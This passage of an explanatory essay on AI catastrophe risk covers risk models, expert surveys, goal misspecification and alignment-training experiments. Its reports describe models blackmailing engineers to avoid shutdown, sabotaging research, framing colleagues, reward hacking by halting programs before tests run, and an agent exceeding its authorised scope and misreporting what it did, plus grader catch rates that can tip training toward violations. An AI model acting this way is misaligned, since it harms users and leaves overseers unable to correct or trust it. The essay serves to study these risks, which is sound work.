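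Turning such proposals into binding rules is harder than agreeing that progress should slow. Competitors that agree to slow down might break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Donald Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down, as was Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, which earns less if companies build fewer models. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry.

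Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes other companies to develop AI faster, even though Anthropic hopes that leading the field will let it push them to compete on safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

So far, warnings have changed companies' plans within weeks, while federal law has moved much more slowly. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that American states were still doing most of the regulating at the end of November, although calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei had compared legislators to a tree that needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and even at the slowest rate in METR's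 data, a doubling every seven months, AI time horizons would double more than five times in three years.

### Dangers without incidents

The warnings of 2026 mostly came from AI agents breaking rules. They resemble the small failures described in the second half of Christiano's essay, but they don't show that the agents were seeking lasting influence. Gradual disempowerment might produce no such incidents, because every system could be working as its owner wished. Wages may even be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers would have little reason to object while they still had the most power to do so.

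Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments track people's influence directly by measuring the share of national income that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still produce. A fall in human influence would be harder to interpret than a break-in, because people might have chosen it. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

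## Putting probabilities on the paths to catastrophe

Analysts can estimate the probability of a scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe by dividing it into steps and estimating how likely each step is. Nuclear engineers do this with two kinds of diagram, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposes adapting for AI. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

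Logic gates connect the parts of a fault tree. An AND gate means every condition below it must hold, while an OR gate means one is enough. If two independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time (AND), and at least one fails 19% of the time (OR).

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the classic fast-path story. The top event is a superintelligent system causing a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction. It requires six conditions, joined by AND:

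- Superintelligence through recursive self-improvement is possible.
- People build a "seed AI", the first system able to improve itself in this way.
- Containment fails, and the resulting superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- People try to make its goals safe and fail, or never try.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

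Reliably preventing any one of the six events would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Further down, the tree has many OR gates, which make catastrophe more likely because any one of their inputs is enough. For example, an attempt to make an AI's goals safe can fail because the theory is wrong, the code has an error or an adversary interferes. If five independent failures each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 41%.

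Barrett and Baum model safeguards as decisions that change the probability of particular failures. These safeguards include review boards that can stop risky projects, confinement built into the AI, other AI systems that enforce limits, and safety research. Takeoff speed determines which safeguards are available. Barrett and Baum connect enhancing human abilities only to slow takeoffs, since even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one. Training a system towards safe goals while it improves also requires a slow takeoff.

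The tree contains no probabilities, and even some of its gates are uncertain. Barrett and Baum do not know whether safe goals require measures before takeoff, measures during it, or both, so they label that gate "AND/OR?". If each kind of measure independently fails 30% of the time, safety fails 9% of the time when either kind is enough and 51% of the time when both are necessary. Disagreement about the tree's structure can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the probabilities.

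In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) later made a first attempt to quantify the risk. They modelled a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, partly over whether an AI system could develop desirable values by itself. Differences between experts had a large effect on the estimated risk, and the best strength of confinement also depended on whose assumptions the model used.

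### How takeoff feeds into risk

Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out Christiano's gradual failures, because no single system needs to gain a decisive advantage in them. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers both kinds of path. It expands Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk into a software model that accepts probabilities. For example, someone who thinks human-level AI is only one breakthrough away can follow that belief through to a sudden jump in capability, a single leading project and a higher chance of world domination.

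*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, which describes the last part of the model, connects takeoff speed to risk in three ways. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct misbehaviour, although this matters less if developers have already aligned the system. Faster economic growth widens the leader's advantage and makes society more likely to depend on AI so heavily that people can no longer switch it off.

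By the model's simple test, a leader could dominate through growth alone once its project produces more than half of world output. If a project starts at 1% and the rest of the economy stands still, it has to grow 99-fold, or 6.6 doublings. That takes 6.6 years if its output doubles yearly and 6.6 months if it doubles monthly. A seven-week lead, about the average time between recent changes of the leading model, would be enough only if output doubled roughly once a week. The MTAIR team treats half of world output as the most a project could need, since people have taken over countries through political manipulation without owning most of the countries' wealth.

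If no project or coalition gains a decisive advantage, the model still includes three kinds of catastrophe. AI systems could pursue flawed measures of what people want, or influence-seeking systems could take power together. Even if AI does what its users want, competition between those users could destroy most of what people value. Two people who disagree about takeoff speed can therefore agree on the total risk, with one expecting domination by a single project and the other a gradual loss of control.

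The MTAIR team acknowledges that this part of the model is too binary. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, as well as worlds in which some advanced systems are aligned and others are not. Both omissions matter most on gradual paths, where people have more time to recover and more systems to rely on.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to calculate a single probability is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and that also make plans and understand how power would help them. He then estimates six premises about what happens by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

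| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
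| This grows until almost all people permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. When he used his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Expecting powerful AI sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because his other original numbers would give only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain. He had probably also become more pessimistic about the later steps.

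His argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, but a fast one would change the probabilities of some premises. It would raise the fifth most directly, because he thinks people are more likely to contain the damage if capabilities grow slowly. It would also raise the fourth, since his main reason for doubting that premise is that people will see smaller failures first and respond to them. The third might rise as well if developers had less time to learn how to align each new generation. Takeoff speed has little effect on the second and sixth premises, and the first depends mainly on when powerful AI arrives.

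Suppose a fast takeoff raised the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 80% and of the fifth from 40% to 70%. The total would rise from 5.1% to 11.1%, or to 16.6% if the third premise also rose from 40% to 60%. These increases are illustrative, but they show how moderate changes to a few premises can more than triple the total.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* maps Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims that researchers can check, such as whether a system knows it is in training. Incidents also provide evidence, though they can support either raising or lowering the probabilities. The attack on Hugging Face closely resembles what Carlsmith calls a "warning shot", in which a fairly weak system escapes confinement or gains unauthorised access. The attack suggests that aligned systems are hard to build, which supports the third premise. If developers fix the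 underlying problem in response, the fourth becomes less likely.

A later absence of incidents would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people detect. More capable systems, aligned or not, will also be better at predicting which behaviour people would correct.

### A worked example with two paths

The risks on fast and gradual paths can be combined by weighting each by how likely the path is:

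*total risk = chance of fast path × risk on it + chance of gradual path × risk on it*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a fast path with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance of a gradual path with a 5% risk. The fast path contributes 6 percentage points and the gradual path 3.5, so the total risk of catastrophe is 9.5%. The table shows the new total when one assumption changes at a time.

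| Assumption | Total if it doubles | Total if it rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast path (30%) | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| Risk on a fast path (20%) | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Risk on a gradual path (5%) | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Doubling the risk on the fast path raises the total risk more than doubling it on any other path. Adding ten percentage points has the largest effect on the gradual path, because that path is more likely, but this also triples the risk there. Doubling is usually the fairer comparison, since estimates of small risks often differ by a factor of two or more.

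The chance of a fast takeoff affects the total risk only because the two paths carry different risks. A policy that turned every fast takeoff into a gradual one would reduce the total from 9.5% to 5%, provided the gradual path stayed as safe. But if both paths carried a 20% risk, the total would be 20% however likely a fast takeoff was. Carlsmith gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. People could lose power to many competing AI systems, just as chimpanzees have no power in a world that no single person or institution rules.

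### Long chains and missing paths

One objection to Carlsmith's method is that a long chain of premises makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are often reluctant to give a premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot give a six-premise argument more than 53%, or a twelve-premise argument more than 28%, even if every premise is certain. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for instance, concerns a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage and attempts to prevent this have failed.

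Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he reduced his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%. These checks are weak, as he partly concedes, because he already had the six premises in mind. A better test would be to give the long and short versions to different people.

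Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* starts from only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. It then lists the ways people might survive, each of which makes one of the premises false. An optimist therefore has to say what will prevent the catastrophe and how likely that is to work, though the underlying mathematics is the same.

The other objection is that trees and chains leave out paths nobody has listed. Barrett and Baum include "other" branches in several parts of their tree, although a modeller would have little basis for assigning them probabilities. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound and suggests adding one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all his premises. He still leaves out both catastrophes caused by people using obedient AI and forms of misalignment that do not involve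 seeking power.

A model that begins with a single disaster can easily leave out gradual loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that happen without one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, an 80% chance of recovering from it, and a 4% chance of losing control permanently without any catastrophe. The total risk is 6%, made up of 2% from unrecovered catastrophes (10% × 20%) and 4% from loss of control without one. A model of catastrophes alone would leave out two-thirds of that risk.

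Both objections imply that, if the estimate for each step is sound, a figure calculated from a list of steps is more likely to be too low than too high. But the estimates themselves may be too high. Carlsmith notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it, and that detailed visions of the distant future usually turn out wrong.

### Which scenarios researchers expect

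A survey of specialists gives a rough idea of how much a typical list of scenarios leaves out. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent questions to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, respondents assigned 26% to war and deliberate misuse combined and 25% to "other", leaving about half for three takeover scenarios: Bostrom's superintelligence and the two halves of Christiano's essay.

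If a quarter of the risk comes from unlisted causes, a model that gives 5% for the listed ones should give about 6.7% overall. If takeover scenarios make up half of the total, 5% for takeover implies about 10% overall. The adjustment is rough because at least a few of the "other" answers were variations on the listed scenarios. The survey team also warned, in the discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, that the categories overlapped and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

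### What surveys ask, and whom

Larger surveys ask directly for the probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates can produce this gap. For example, if four-fifths of respondents said 5% and the rest said 61%, the median would be 5% and the mean about 16%.

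The median matches Carlsmith's original figure, but his covers only power-seeking AI before 2070, while the survey question had no deadline and included misuse by people. Someone who agreed with all of his numbers should therefore have given the survey a higher answer.

Wording also affects how worried researchers appear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. The 38% came from a question about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as an example. That question also asked respondents to assume that AI could outperform people at every task, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out.

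Estimates vary even more with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% among people about to attend a Harvard event on AI risk, though they had chosen to come and answered a slightly different question. In surveys from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about 20%, while technical researchers gave about 7%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Neither group is a neutral sample. People who study the risk often do so because it worries them, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about basic safety concepts.

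The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a weaker standard of harm, catastrophic outcomes, which need not threaten human survival. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over several rounds and judged each more than 5% likely to cause such outcomes. The chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 70% if the risks were independent, but they clearly overlap. For example, competition between developers can make cyberattacks more likely. The results are more useful for ranking risks than for estimating the chance of extinction. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics were among the five risks that experts considered most severe over the next five years.

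Forecasts can be misreported even when the question is worded correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. But a forecaster could think rapid progress 40% likely and still expect only 23% of the panel to choose that description. The institute corrected the report after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

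In November 2026, researchers put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The typical answer was about 10%, twice the human median (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). This adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from text that probably included earlier surveys and arguments about them.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that there is little empirical evidence behind any of these probabilities and recommends other ways to express uncertainty. A simple one is to calculate with ranges. In the two-path example, suppose the chance of a fast path is between 10% and 60%, the risk on it between 5% and 50%, and the risk on a gradual path between 1% and 20%. The total risk is then between 1.4% and 38%, almost as wide a range as Carlsmith's. A safety measure worth taking at 1.4% is worth taking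 anywhere in that range, but whether to take one that is justified only above 20% depends on which assumptions are right.

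## What research into safe goal specification tries to do

Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe AI systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. Research into goal specification aims to lower that probability by finding ways to give a system the goals its developers intend and to check that it has them. In his calculation, halving the 40% would halve the total risk, from about 5% to 2.5%.

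### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Developers can write down an objective that differs from what they want, a mistake researchers call misspecification. Even if they write down the right objective, the system they train can learn to pursue a different one, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) documents a case where a misspecified goal led to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Jose and Stastny rewarded a language model for code that passed a set of tests, whereas a programmer wants code that solves the problem. The tests contained errors, so a correct solution would fail them. The model could cheat by, for example, ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it eventually did so in almost every answer.

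*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation, which comes from a simple game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but both goals earned equal reward during training. Even if the coin had been somewhere else in 1% of levels, an agent that only ran right would still have earned 99% of the reward, so training would have done little to correct it.

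*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only if a system could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but behaves as though it had another goal. A system that stops working there is usually less dangerous. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that an agent that keeps its abilities can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. More capability can therefore make the problem worse. In an example from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a planning system with a biased measure of what is good gets better at reaching the wrong goal as it gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

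The two problems also need different remedies. Correct tests would have removed the reward for cheating in the coding experiment, but the game already had the right reward and needed more varied levels. Developers of language models face both problems and often find it hard to tell which one caused a particular failure.

### Working out the theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, ran an early research programme that tried to solve these problems before anyone could build the systems concerned. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into designing highly reliable agents, making the remaining errors tolerable, and specifying values. Little was known about how advanced systems would work, so they looked for theory that would apply to many possible designs.

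Most of the agenda concerned reliable agents, and some of its questions bear directly on takeoff. Vingean reflection, for example, is the problem of how a system can justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself when it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do. Logical uncertainty is the problem of how a system should reason about a question, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, when it has enough information to settle the question but not enough time to compute the answer.

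In *The Value Learning Problem*, the last of six papers supporting the agenda (MIRI, *New report*, 2015), Soares shared Bostrom's concern about badly stated goals. His opening example is a system told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from the human body. Even if the goal also protects the patient, it doesn't specify how the system may obtain money, laboratories and test subjects.

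Nobody could list every such omission in advance, so Soares discusses systems that learn what to value, for instance from human-labelled examples. But labels can leave the same ambiguity as the coin game. If every patient in the "good" examples is both healthy and smiling, the labels don't show which trait matters.

The agenda later attracted both grants and criticism. A commenter on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought even a primitive prototype would be immensely valuable. MIRI itself partly moved towards existing technology when its *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, which would take up about half of the team's time.

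### Learning a goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned the idea of learning values from people into a mathematical game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and at each step they receive the same reward:

*reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)*

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a_H* and *a_R* are the actions of the person and the robot, and *θ* (theta) represents what the person wants, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ* and updates them as it observes the person.

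Suppose a robot is bringing someone a drink and thinks there is a 60% chance that they want coffee and a 40% chance that they want tea. The right drink earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 1. Bringing coffee immediately has an expected reward of 2 points, while asking first gives 9, so the robot asks without needing a separate rule to do so. It would act without asking only if it were more than 95% sure which drink the person wanted.

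The person also benefits from teaching the robot, because the two share the reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that teaching could be harder than demonstrating a task well, since the best teacher also has to consider how the robot learns.

The approach fails if the robot has the wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Suppose it assumes that people choose what they want 90% of the time, and it watches a smoker who wants to quit but buys cigarettes on eight days out of ten. Each purchase multiplies the robot's odds that he wants to smoke by nine, and each day without a purchase divides them by nine. If the robot starts with even odds, after ten days it puts the odds that he wants to smoke at 9^6 to 1, or more than 500,000 to 1.

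The robot then assigns no value to asking him, so it loses the chance to discover its mistake. Further observation only increases its confidence. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) relaxed the original assumption that people act rationally and made larger versions of the game solvable. But the robot still needs a model of human behaviour, and it can be confidently wrong if that model is inaccurate.

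Even an accurate model of human behaviour would miss some of what people value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can show. He argues that human values have a rational structure, which would let an AI system infer some of them from others.

A system that is learning its goals might also interfere with the learning process. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that the system already has values while it learns new ones. For example, a system that currently values saving electricity and will adopt whatever goal its user chooses next might ask leading questions to influence that choice. Armstrong says the problem can be fully solved for systems that use probabilities over possible goals, but that this may be too restrictive for more general systems.

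### Feedback, constitutions and reasoning about rules

Developers of language models use a less formal method, training the model with feedback on its answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which built partly on MIRI's work, set out a research programme for this method. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to score well on those predictions. Other AI systems now provide some of the feedback, because they can judge far more answers than people can.

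AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, also estimated the risk from power-seeking AI.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how such a constitution can be used to train a model. They first trained a small model on artificial documents that discussed the constitution's rules. The model then answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, along with instructions to consider the rules as it reasoned. They trained it on these answers with the constitution removed, so that it would learn to apply the rules without being told to. Finally, an AI judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

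A published constitution makes misspecification easier to find, because anyone can read it and object. Developers still have to test separately whether the model has acquired the intended values.

### Training a model on the reasons for its behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 out of this behaviour. In their tests, it misbehaved 22% of the time when it had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

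They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down similar opportunities, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethical obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset worked equally well, with about 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the largest set of transcripts about the AI's own temptations. In the smaller dataset's transcripts, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Before training on it, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise each answer to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

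The advice data result is the most encouraging because giving advice is so different from the situations in the test. A model that had only memorised how to respond to a familiar temptation would probably have gained little from the advice data. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar benefit from constitution-based methods that act while a model is running, which almost completely stopped a model from leaking embarrassing information in simulated tasks.

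But good results on one test do not rule out other failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

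In a further experiment, the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment did not test what happens when rewards and rules conflict. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

### When training rewards cheating

Jose and Stastny tested the effects of such a conflict in their coding experiment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 problems with faulty tests and gave it hints about how to exploit them. They then tested the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it for misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

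In five runs without any countermeasure, the models that learned to cheat had combined misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36, where higher is worse. Misalignment rose as cheating increased, but showed no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the model was told during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, it still cheated on the coding problems, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The model probably associates cheating with misalignment more generally, unless it is told that cheating is acceptable.

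Jose and Stastny also tried giving this permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then expressed this view and argued for it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than the models that had not seen the documents. The values a model expresses can therefore be a poor predictor of how later training will change it. Training on documents did have the intended effect when they taught the model a new association instead of contradicting an existing one.

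Khursheed and colleagues then used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to test whether training on a constitution protects a model from bad rewards. Rewarding the model for cheating on coding tasks raised its cheating rate from 3% to 38% on one set of held-out tasks. Models that had first learned a constitution that forbade cheating also learned to cheat, even when an AI judge kept rewarding them for following the constitution in other conversations.

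In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Constitution training slowed the resulting change in behaviour but did not stop it. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One argued that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The models seem to have reinterpreted their rules instead of forgetting them.

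On a set of simpler text tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same reward-hacking training. Severe misbehaviour unrelated to the training also stayed near zero, so reward hacking does not always lead to wider misbehaviour the way it did in Jose and Stastny's experiment. The two teams used different models and training methods, and neither experiment can show how often this would happen in a company's own training.

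Companies could also accidentally teach models to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models could learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of their training examples contained it. Later reinforcement learning increased the behaviour and extended it to other kinds of task. Companies therefore have to check their training examples and rewards as carefully as their constitutions.

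### What the incidents of 2026 suggest about goals

Incidents inside AI companies provide evidence about much more capable models, but without experimental controls. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, found that the agents in the July incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

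This fits reward hacking better than a lasting drive for power, but an interest in scoring could serve either aim. Knowing where the behaviour came from would help. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra look more like difficulty balancing two objectives. OpenAI shelved the model because it exceeded its authorised scope and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety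 systems, said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

A small change in how often graders catch violations can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and has a 50% chance of doing so within its limits, or a 95% chance if it exceeds them. Graders deduct 2 points when they catch a violation. If they catch one violation in four, exceeding the limits earns an average of 0.45 extra points but brings an average penalty of 0.5, so training favours staying within the limits. If they catch only one in five, the average penalty falls to 0.4 points and training favours exceeding them.

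Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Whether that works depends on how reliably graders recognise the correct behaviour.

### Systems above human level

The experiments show that training can improve a model's behaviour in situations very different from the training examples, which suggests that developers can do more than suppress bad behaviour one test at a time. They also show that misspecified rewards can cause wider misbehaviour in real models. Neither result shows whether the same methods would work on a system more capable than the people supervising it.

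One reason is that the experimenters already knew which answers were wrong. Jose and Stastny, for example, had planted the errors in their tests. Graders of superhuman research might be unable to tell a real discovery from a convincing false one. In the invented example, catching slightly fewer violations was enough to reverse what training rewarded. AI graders could help if they do not share the same blind spots or goals.

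Tests of weaker models may also be poor evidence about stronger ones. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that some models that appear compliant may not understand what is at stake, so they could misbehave as they become more capable. A superhuman system might instead understand the test well enough to attempt a treacherous turn.

Even a perfect test record leaves some risk. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that faced 10,000 similar situations a day would fail in about 30 of them. People can investigate and correct such failures in today's models, but one failure by a superhuman system might prevent any correction.

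Kutasov and colleagues call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem and have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. Their experiments also do not show whether a model would give its own values to a successor it designed. Soares and Fallenstein raised a version of that question before such systems existed. It becomes a practical question once AI does much of the research, including alignment research.

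## When research done in advance is worth more than research done later

If AI will soon do much of the alignment research, funders could save their money until then. Later researchers will know what the dangerous systems look like, and AI may do the same work more cheaply. But research is worth nothing if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Whether to fund research now therefore depends on how much more productive later research would be and how likely it is to come too late.

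### How the value of research changes over time

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) starts from Ord's argument that the best time to do a piece of work depends on the kind of work. Research on a specific danger is usually better done later, because people see distant problems less clearly. For example, a method for checking hand-written rules would be of little use for a system that learned its behaviour from data. But work that sets a field's direction or brings in new researchers is usually more valuable early, because it improves the field's later work.

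Cotton-Barratt adds that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do some specific research early. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on making it safe. If it arrives soon, only today's researchers can help, and each piece of their work matters more because less is done overall.

His model of diminishing returns begins with a problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose a solution could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 units of research, where a unit might be a year of one researcher's work, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between them. Going from 100 units to 1,000 then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much extra work. The value of one more unit is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ *x*, where *x* is the total research that will have been done by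 the time the solution is needed.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives early, when 100 units of research exist, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, when 1,000 exist. If the value of a unit is proportional to the fractional increase it brings, then:

*unit done now = 0.2 × 1/100 + 0.8 × 1/1,000 = 0.0028*

*unit done after the early date has passed = 0.8 × 1/1,000 = 0.0008*

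Most of the value of a unit of research done now comes from the less likely case, in which AI arrives early. A postponed unit has value only if AI arrives late, so postponing is better only if later research is more than 3.5 times as productive. The table shows how this threshold changes with the chance of early arrival and the growth of the field, assuming 100 units exist at the early date.

| Chance of early arrival | 200 units by the late date | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
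|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | 26 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 11 times | 101 times |

In this model, rapid growth in a field favours early research, because each later unit of research adds little to a total that is already large.

The same threshold applies to training new researchers. If they will be ready only after the early date, a year spent training them must add more than 3.5 years of later research to be worth more than a year of research now. One recruit who stays in the field for a decade would add enough.

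If the early and late cases need separate research, funders can also use the model to help divide effort between them. When the late case has 1,000 units of research, an extra unit is equally valuable in both cases if the early case has 250, since 0.2/250 equals 0.8/1,000. Below 250, funders should favour the early case, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

### Estimates of the real values

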